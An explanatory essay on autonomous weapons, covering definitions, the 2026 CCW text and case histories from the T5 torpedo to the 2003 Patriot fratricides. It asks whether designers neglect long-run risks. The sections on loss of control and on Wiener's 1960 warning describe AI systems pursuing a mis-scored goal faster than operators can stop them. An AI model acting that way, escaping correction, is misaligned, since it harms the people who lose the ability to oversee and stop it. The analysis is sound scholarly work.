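# Autonomous weapons and the claim that their designers neglect long-run consequences

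## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human action after someone has activated it. Since the 1940s militaries have built weapons that carry out more and more of an attack by themselves, from torpedoes that steer towards a sound to drones that can search an area and strike what they find. Since 2014 governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus.

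A second argument, made by critics who include some former defence officials, is that the people who commission and design autonomous weapons think hard about beating a human enemy and too little about other possible consequences, such as accidents, escalation, others obtaining copies of the weapons, seizures of power, and AI systems that nobody can control. This is a claim about people's priorities and where those priorities come from. It is rather hard to check, and doing so requires defining some terms.

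### One attack, step by step

An attack has roughly six steps. People or machines find an object, identify it, track it, select it as the target, strike it, and assess whether the strike worked. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list aiming, the timing of the shot and detonation separately. Their main point, which holds for either list, is that calling a weapon "autonomous" means little until one names the task the machine has taken over. Four familiar weapons divide these tasks between people and machines in very different ways.

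| Step | Remotely flown drone | Guided air-to-air missile | Ship's defensive gun, automatic mode | Loitering munition, no operator link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Human | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Human | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Human, with some automation | Machine, after launch | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Human | Human | Machine | Machine |
| Strike | Human fires | Machine steers to the target | Machine | Machine |
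| Assess | Human | Human | Machine | Human, if anyone |

The remotely flown drone is the least autonomous of the four, though it is the one most people picture. A person controls any use of its weapons, even when the crew is a continent away.

With a guided missile, the human's role ends at launch. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires an American AIM-120, and the missile's radar then corrects its course. Lipton (2023) reported for The New York Times that such weapons generally cannot be called back. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has compared the missile to a police dog sent after a suspect. It counts as semi-autonomous because it guides itself but attacks only a target that a human has selected.

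American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, since 1980. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions that the gun performs autonomously. Phalanx works this way because it exists to stop missiles that have already got past the fleet's other defences, and a sailor who had to approve each engagement could easily be too late. By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with an autonomous mode like this in 2015.

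A loitering munition is a missile or drone that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, mentions the Israeli Harpy 2, which carries 51 pounds of explosive, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology). When such a weapon works without a link to an operator, its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but may not know which object it will hit, or when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) attributes this uncertainty to the way autonomous weapons work in general. Other small attack drones leave the choice of target to a person. The Bumblebee, in use in Ukraine, finishes an attack by itself once a human has picked the target, according to *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (Transformer). Sometimes only a software choice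 keeps the human involved, which is one reason outsiders often cannot tell how much a person had to do with a given strike.

People in the field describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks unless the person supervising it steps in. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop. The value of a supervisor's veto depends on how much time there is to use it. Phalanx, which shoots at missiles and aircraft, fires 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550, so it can empty its magazine in about twenty seconds. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's page, describes a later version with control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun engages, so the same gun can have a human in the loop or on it. American policy does not require a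 human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often speak as though it does.

### Why definitions differ

Part of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Scharre and Horowitz found that people use the word for three separate things: the human's relation to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision being automated. A land mine is fully autonomous in the first sense, since nobody approves the explosion, even though its switch is very simple. CEPA, a think tank, classifies weapons by predictability and calls mines and traditional homing missiles "automatic" because they cannot deviate from their intended purpose.

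Disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons also reflects the parties' interests. In a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group named the controversial points: whether to include existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must have, and whether to separate lethal from non-lethal weapons. A navy with the Phalanx defensive system on its ships has an obvious reason to want it excluded. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of civil society groups, have urged states to keep the description broad. But Russell, who wants a ban, would still exclude antimissile systems because they shoot at missiles, not people.

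In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW agreed on a text, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement as a first step towards possible treaty talks. The core of the text was already in a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The draft covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It still covers a system if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand.

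According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, whatever purpose its makers had in mind; the group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation, from a category within which the system determines what to hit. For example, a commander who sends a weapon against an armoured column that his staff have located has selected the target himself, but if he sends it against "tanks", the weapon makes the selection.

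American policy draws the line slightly differently. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups". Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* quoted this definition to a committee of the British Parliament. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that its makers intend only for targets a human has chosen, could be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the Geneva text. The Geneva text is not binding so far, and Türkiye put on record its view that the description does not prejudge future understandings.

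### The designers and what they must deliver

In this argument, "designers" means everyone who shapes a weapon before anyone uses it. Staff officers write the requirement, the official statement of what a new weapon must do. Ministries and legislatures supply the money and expect a working system on schedule. Engineers must meet the requirement at the agreed price, testers report whether they have met it, and lawyers assess whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. A senior official then approves or rejects the weapon.

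Much of this work happens well before a soldier sees the weapon. In an event note on a meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes procurement as the phase when officials specify how human and machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance, which means collecting evidence that a system works as intended. The American directive, in the text annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, also covers design, development, acquisition and testing, as well as fielding and use. It applies to the military departments and the Joint Staff, among others.

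Each group involved in developing a weapon is responsible for its own part. For a gun like Phalanx, the requirement is to stop a missile, the engineers are responsible for accuracy and rate of fire, and the testers check whether the gun brings the missile down. If other navies copy the gun, or very short reaction times make a crisis at sea more dangerous, it is hard to name an office that failed to deliver what it promised.

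AI companies make it harder to say who counts as a designer of autonomous weapons, because they could help shape a weapon without building it. Transformer reports a concern that a general-purpose model running in a data centre could contribute to most of the decisions leading up to a strike, even if a smaller program on the drone makes the final one.

### Consequences, near and far

The consequence closest to the battlefield is the unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organization, suggested the case of children with toy guns when it recruited Russell to its campaign in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a less obvious case in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which an army borrows a civilian bus to move troops and the weapon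 arrives after the bus has been returned. The ICRC also doubts that a machine attacking people could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

Other harms affect the war as a whole. A false alarm might set off real, automated retaliation. An enemy might hack the software and turn the weapons on their owners.

Long-run consequences, in the strict sense, are those that reach beyond the engagement and the war at hand. Weapons spread, and the ICRC expects that armed groups and criminals may acquire or modify autonomous ones, and that police forces may use them in ways that human rights law would probably forbid. Rivals respond in kind, because steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a pattern that scholars call the security dilemma. Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily. Russell adds that autonomous weapons could make mass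 killing cheap. In a scenario he calls speculative, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, a shipping container might hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all because none needs a supervisor.

The two most distant dangers concern who, or what, commands force. One is that a small group seizes power using machines that, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse an order. The other is loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its operators do not intend and they cannot correct it in time. Loss of control does not require a conscious machine that hates people, an idea Russell dismisses as never having been a real problem.

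There is less evidence about consequences further from the battlefield, and they tend to harm people other than the weapon's buyers, though they are not necessarily less important. Investigators can examine a burnt-out bus, but nobody has examined an attack by a million drones. A gun that fires on its own side's aircraft quickly hurts the people who bought it, whereas the spread of a weapon may harm another country twenty years later.

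### Three claims in one

Critics claim that designers attend mainly to human adversaries, that they give the wider risks too little weight, and that this neglect has a particular cause. One can accept the first statement without accepting the other two.

The first statement can largely be checked against requirements, budgets, test plans and memoirs. It is also the least damning, since armed forces pay designers to defeat adversaries. "Mainly" cannot mean "only" here, because even Russell, a critic of these programmes, wrote that military planners already take cyber-infiltration and escalation seriously.

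No quantity of documents will settle the second. "Too little" compares an amount with some right amount, and somebody has to say what the right amount is. The usual standard in economics compares expected harm with cost. If a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, the disaster would do damage *L*, and the safeguard costs *C*, then it is worth having when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

The rule is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has a figure for how often coups are carried out with drones, and a fair estimate of *C* has to include the ships and battles that a military might lose because it lacked a faster weapon. A more modest test is whether the designers kept to the rules, test levels and risk estimates that they had themselves accepted. Failing that test is hard to excuse, though passing it proves little if they set low standards. Hindsight is a poor substitute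 for either test, because a reckless decision can turn out well and an accident can follow a sensible one.

The third statement is the hardest to test, because different causes can produce the same decision. Suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage worldwide by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. One designer knows this but is accountable only for the tenth of the damage that would fall on her own country, so she values the safeguard at $5 million and declines it. A colleague would count all the damage but believes that the safeguard reduces the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points. He also values it at $5 million and declines it.

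Her refusal fits the *structural explanation*, that rivalry, budgets and institutions reward neglect even when the people involved know the risk. His refusal fits the *foresight explanation*, that designers do not see the risk or misjudge its size. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since a briefing might change his mind but would not change hers.

### What each explanation predicts

If structural incentives are the cause, there should be records of warnings that reached decision-makers before they made their decision. Some of those decision-makers should have accepted the warnings and kept building. Transformer describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone keeps going because no one trusts an opponent to stop. New information should therefore change little. Decisions should change when the incentives do, for instance when a rival accepts verifiable limits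 or an office gains the power to refuse a weapon.

If a lack of foresight is the cause, warnings should be missing from the record, or present but disbelieved, and better information should change decisions even when the rivalry stays the same. At least one decision about another class of weapon fits this pattern. According to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that the weapons would reduce American security, and he renounced them unilaterally in 1969, during the Cold War. An argument can therefore change a government's decision. But this argument concerned harm to the United States itself, so it is weak evidence that information would have as much effect when the harm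 falls on others.

The two explanations also overlap. An institution that pays nobody to study how its weapons spread will have no warnings about spread in its files, and that ignorance has a structural cause. People may also dismiss a risk because they sincerely doubt it or because doing so serves their interests. In November 2017 the Russian ambassador to the CCW talks angrily told Russell that the weapons he described could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, although a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled a small attack drone, the Kargu, earlier that year. The ambassador may have misjudged the technology, but he also represented a government that did not want a treaty.

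Designers may also have seen a risk, believed it was real, weighed it properly and concluded that the enemy was the greater danger, a possibility critics tend to overlook. In that case the second statement is false and there is no neglect to explain.

The most informative cases are those in which only one thing changed. Either a credible warning arrived while the rivalry continued unchanged, or the rivalry eased while nobody learned anything new. Few cases will be this clear, but for each period from 1943 onwards one can ask what people had foreseen, who had read their predictions, what they then decided, and what would have had to be different for them to decide otherwise.

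## 1943 to 1990: homing weapons, automated defences and the first warnings

In 1943 the German navy needed a torpedo that could hit the small warships guarding Atlantic convoys. An ordinary torpedo ran straight towards the point where the crew expected the target to be, so an escort that changed course in time was usually safe. The T5, which U-boats first fired in numbers that September, had underwater microphones in its nose and steered towards propeller noise, so the crew only had to aim it in roughly the right direction.

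Because the T5 could also home on the propellers of the U-boat that fired it, its designers made the warhead arm only after about 400 metres, and crews had orders to dive deep after firing and keep silent. Historians have long suspected that U-972, which disappeared that winter, was nevertheless sunk by its own torpedo, but nobody has proved it. Within weeks of the first attacks, Allied escorts were towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away.

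### Speed, distance and lost communications

Later weapons carried out more of the attack themselves because the enemy moved too fast for a person to respond or was too far away to see, or because nobody could contact the weapon after launch.

The US Navy introduced the CAPTOR mine in 1979 to close the deep passages that Soviet submarines used to reach the Atlantic. It was a capsule moored to the seabed with a homing torpedo inside. Because radio barely penetrates seawater, the mine had to operate without communications. Once people had decided where and when to lay it, they made no further decisions. Its sensors monitored the water for months, filtered out surface ships, and released the torpedo when a submarine came within range.

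At sea, the problem was the speed of incoming missiles. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and other navies realised how little they had to stop such an attack. The Phalanx gun was one American response. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

Aegis, a combat system that entered service on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983, was designed to defend a carrier group against dozens of missiles fired at once by Soviet bombers and submarines. Crews can run it in several modes, in which a person either approves each engagement or supervises and can stop it. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires on anything that fits the crew's preset rules about speed, height and direction. The designers left the choice of mode to the captain, and a cautious choice could also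 be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automated Phalanx gun was on standby.

The US Navy deployed the anti-ship Tomahawk in the early 1980s to attack ships at long range. It could fly about 250 nautical miles, far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it. The flight took roughly half an hour, during which a Soviet warship making 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles. The missile was therefore designed to fly to the area where the target was expected to be, then follow a search pattern until its sensors found a ship that seemed to match. Naval officers worried that it might hit another ship in the area. The Navy never fired the missile in combat and had withdrawn it by the mid-1990s, once the Soviet fleet no longer threatened to fight in the open ocean.

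Israel built the Harpy, an early loitering munition, in the late 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Radar-seeking missiles stay in the air for only a few minutes, so radar crews had learned to protect themselves by switching off. The Harpy could circle for a couple of hours and dive when a radar came back on. It attacked only sources of the right kind of signal, which made it more selective than a weapon that finds targets by shape, but its seeker could not detect who was near the radar.

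All of these weapons made military sense, and their designers gave each one some narrow protection against hitting the wrong target. Most of these protections relied on where the weapon was used, since a mine in deep water or a missile far out at sea is unlikely to encounter many civilians.

### Wiener on machines too fast to correct

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had himself developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. The hard part was predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) describes how Wiener came to treat his predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of human thought in general.

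Less than two years after the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper to use in work on guided missiles. He refused and published his answer as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), in which he argued that giving out information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted. The letter is about how governments use what scientists give them, and does not mention machine speed or loss of control.

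Navies and air forces went on to use many guided missiles against ships and aircraft, although Wiener had thought their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get his paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal to supply it was a protest and would not stop the work.

Wiener made the argument about speed thirteen years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that people might sooner or later be able to understand any machine they built, but worried that this could happen long after the machine had finished its task.

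He argued that being able to switch a machine off does not solve this, because a person also needs to know when to do it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. The off switch is useless if the machine can do irreversible damage before the operator has noticed that something is wrong, decided what to do, and acted.

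Wiener thought it quite likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train the machines on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games, and what they learned would depend on how the games were scored. If the scoring did not match the country's actual goals, a machine might sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points". This is an early statement of what AI researchers now call the alignment problem.

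Wiener's warning was also speculative in 1960. The homing weapons of the next thirty years did not learn, and their rules were simple enough for an engineer to read. Before 1990, a designer could have ignored his point about scoring without consequence, but his point about time already applied to a gun that had five seconds to stop a missile.

### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to build machines that could handle situations that existing automatic weapons could not. The plan includes a story about a computerised radar in a recent conflict. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in groups of four aircraft that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Any person could have seen what to do, but programmers had to recreate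 the situation at home, write new software and fly it out, which took several days.

DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech, and plan when events did not go as expected. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, starting with $50 million in the 1984 budget year. Three military projects were to guide the research: a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group. Further ahead, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could travel long distances to scout and attack. Its targets included real-time understanding of 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

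DARPA listed eight factors it had weighed in choosing these projects, including whether an application would greatly increase military capability, whether it would advance the technology, whether all three services had a part, and how easily the results could be put into use. None of the eight concerned accidents, escalation, or what would happen when other countries had the same machines, even though the radar story involved an enemy that did.

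DARPA did acknowledge the danger, reporting that commanders were "particularly concerned" about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly. Its most extreme example was defence against nuclear missiles, where it wrote that people would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, even though the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. It treated this as a reason to build better computers. It also claimed that the new weapons would make a major war less likely by strengthening defence against massed forces. This is possible, but the plan's opening chapters give no argument for it beyond the strength of the weapons.

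Time magazine described a $900,000 prototype vehicle that confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. The Pentagon hoped the vehicle would reach 25 miles an hour by the 1990s, but the vision system alone needed nearly ten billion instructions a second, about ten times what the supercomputers of the day could manage. DARPA ended the vehicle project by the end of the 1980s. The programme as a whole ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. It paid for useful research on chips, parallel computers and planning software, but did not produce the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

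Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that American computer scientists had formed in the early 1980s because they feared an accidental nuclear war, criticised the plan soon after DARPA published it. Its members argued that DARPA was relying on computers for what they did worst, coping with situations nobody had foreseen. They also feared that leaders who believed in such machines would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. DARPA agreed about existing computers, since its radar story makes the same point. The two sides disagreed about whether the next generation would be different.

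### Parnas and the missile shield

The dispute became more serious when it extended to nuclear weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was meant to use sensors and weapons in space and on the ground to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to detect the attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check the results.

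David Parnas, a software engineer with a long record of military consulting, sat on the panel that advised the programme on computing. Its nine members each received $1,000 a day (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, The New York Times). Parnas resigned in June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. He said he objected because nobody could ever trust this software, not because he opposed weapons work.

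Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with how software differs from other engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in the stress, so an engineer can test some cases and use mathematics to cover those in between. Software has no such continuity. A program has an enormous number of possible states, and one of them may contain a disastrous error that tests of neighbouring states will not show. Programmers make software reliable mainly by using and correcting it. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of army trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

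That method could not work for the missile shield. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Once the war started, programmers would have no time to correct the program, and people would have little chance to intervene.

Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. He called the expert-system approach dangerous, although DARPA had described expert systems as perhaps the most stunning of recent advances. These programs are built from rules of thumb that human experts give. The rules turn out to be incomplete and inconsistent, and each time a program fails, programmers add another rule, until nobody can predict its behaviour.

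The rest of the panel answered him that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist within several years. The programme's managers adopted this conclusion in a covering memorandum in February 1986. But the panel also gave its critics a good deal of support, calling battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence. It complained that contractors had designed sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something they could easily add later, at less than five percent of the cost.

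The panel answered the objection about testing by pointing out that nobody had ever tested the American nuclear deterrent at full scale either. People trusted it because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If a missile has hit the target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100 missiles. The panel therefore proposed a shield made up of loosely connected groups, each able to fight by itself, so that testers could check the parts and infer how the whole would perform. Tight coordination would have improved performance by only about 20 percent in the cases the panel examined, so giving most of it up seemed worthwhile.

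This deals with faults that spread from one part of a system to another, but not with an error that all the parts share. Suppose each of 100 interceptors has an 80 percent chance of a hit, but there is a 5 percent chance that the program they all run makes a wrong assumption about decoys, so that every one of them misses. The expected number of hits falls only from 80 to 76, but there is now a 5 percent chance of no defence at all, and adding more interceptors does not reduce it. Parnas had said that programmers could not know about enemy decoys in advance.

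The two sides were also judging the shield against different goals. Parnas took the President's stated goal literally and asked whether the country could rely on the shield enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought that even a later one would do its job if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A system that fails one time in twenty is hopeless by Parnas's standard but might be quite good by the panel's.

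The panel was less thorough on human control. It wrote that people must control strategic forces, but that a purely defensive force might not need as much control as an offensive one. It noted that none of the proposed space weapons could do damage on the ground, and that earlier warning might give leaders more time to decide. These are fair points, but they leave out how Soviet commanders might react to seeing a missile defence switch itself on in a crisis.

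Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, spoke at a public debate that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility held in 1985. Bowyer (2002) proposed using their arguments to teach students about safety-critical software. The United States did not build the shield, so events never settled the dispute.

### The Soviet false alarm and the *Vincennes*

While Parnas and his critics argued about a machine that had not been built, the warning systems already in use to alert people when to consider launching nuclear weapons sometimes failed.

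Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations were very bad. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

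The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles. Still, he was right for reasons that nobody had programmed into the system, and he had just enough time to think of them.

American officers had faced a similar situation in June 1980. Borning (1987), a computer scientist, describes how missile crews went on higher alert and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Senior duty officers at three headquarters conferred. One headquarters had no sign of an attack, the numbers on the displays at the other two followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. Here too, several people had separate sources to compare, and the officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

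On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading correct information from the ship's Aegis system. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Aegis was not in its automatic mode, so the decision to fire was made by a human, Captain Will Rogers. He ordered two missiles fired at the plane, and all 290 people aboard died.

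Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's account with the data from the ship's system. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the inquiry's findings with the first official version, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given the public.

| | First official account | Inquiry |
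|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | Between 400 and 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The inquiry found that the crew had misread the data on their displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quoted Fogarty's conclusion that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. In other words, the crew may have expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

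The display made that mistake easier, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, somebody had to compare successive altitude figures on a smaller screen during a gun battle. The designers had built a radar that could measure an aircraft's height very accurately, but had given much less thought to how a frightened crew would use the number.

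In response, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the Navy would modify the displays and use psychological tests in selecting Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action. In a memorandum that the Pentagon released with Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Carlucci approved the report and withdrew an administrative censure. He and Crowe said that the crew had not been negligent and that Iran bore a heavy share of the blame.

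The case counts against the idea that a human in the loop is enough, since the captain could judge only the information he got from his crew and their screens. It does not show that full automation would have been safer, because nobody knows what rules the crew would have set in automatic mode that morning, and in the Patriot accidents of 2003 the system itself misidentified friendly aircraft.

### What designers handled and what outsiders raised

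Designers in this period dealt best with risks to their own side. The T5 torpedo had an arming distance so that it would not sink the submarine that fired it if it turned back. A failed shield would leave American cities open to attack, so the programme's own panel worked hard on software reliability, and much of its advice was good. The Navy also changed a display whose faults had killed foreigners, but only after the deaths in the *Vincennes* incident had drawn worldwide attention.

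DARPA recorded its commanders' concern about escalation from peace to war, but then left it out of its criteria for choosing projects. This is some evidence for the structural explanation, because the people in charge knew of the risk and had no reason within their programme to act on it. The evidence is limited, because other offices may have studied escalation in documents that are still secret, and DARPA seems to have sincerely believed that stronger defences would prevent wars.

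Outsiders, in a loose sense of the word, raised the dangers furthest from the battlefield. Wiener, who had designed an automatic gun, wrote about machines that pursue the wrong goal too fast for anyone to stop them, and about scientists who give power to people they do not trust. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned that leaders would give up decisions to machines. Parnas had sat on the government's own panel. His warning reached the people in charge, and their reply shows that they understood it. But his subject was whether the shield would work, a question weapons designers already have every reason to ask.

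Nobody paid much attention to the spread of weapons. Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s, and the United States objected strongly about ten years later, when Israel prepared to upgrade the ones China already had.

The anti-ship Tomahawk comes close to a test that would separate the two explanations, in which the rivalry eases but nobody learns anything new. Naval officers had known throughout the 1980s that the missile might hit the wrong ship. The Navy kept it while the Soviet fleet was a threat and withdrew it soon after that threat had gone, which fits the view that rivalry had kept a known risk acceptable. But the end of the rivalry also removed the missile's targets, and a navy will usually give up a weapon without targets, however safe it is.

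## 1991 to 2012: armed robots, friendly-fire accidents and the first written policy

While the US Navy was giving up its anti-ship Tomahawk, the US Army came to rely more on automation in Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. An Army specialist had warned about the danger eleven years earlier. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the Army faced no comparable rival, so the case is useful for studying other reasons why people ignore warnings.

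### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The specialist was John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley explains that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. The rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies that high, and a wasted interceptor hardly matters in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, among its own side's jets. Hawley's early work suggested that the borrowed rules were too "brittle", meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

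In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Scuds arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of the engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Soldiers reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the crews shot none down. The Army came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself" about Patriot.

The same war had given it a reason for doubt. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and it stored the number one tenth with a rounding error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its timing was wrong by

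3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer searched the wrong part of the sky. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, technical specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction. They had not treated it as urgent because they doubted soldiers would run the computer for so long.

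In 1992 Hawley was studying automation for the Army's air-defence school at Fort Bliss. He concluded from the research on people and machines that the Army would get into trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He warned the people who developed the system and trained its crews, and made the argument in a paper, but "got nowhere".

### Eleven engagements, two of them friendly

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged its performance against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

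On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. A British board of inquiry later found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no valid reply. The equipment for a direct link to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react fast and trust the system, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

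In another incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot, thinking it was an enemy battery, attacked its radar.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anything was fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Hawley describes what happened on 2 April, when radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But once a launcher was ready, the computer could fire it without further human action, and the first available one fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

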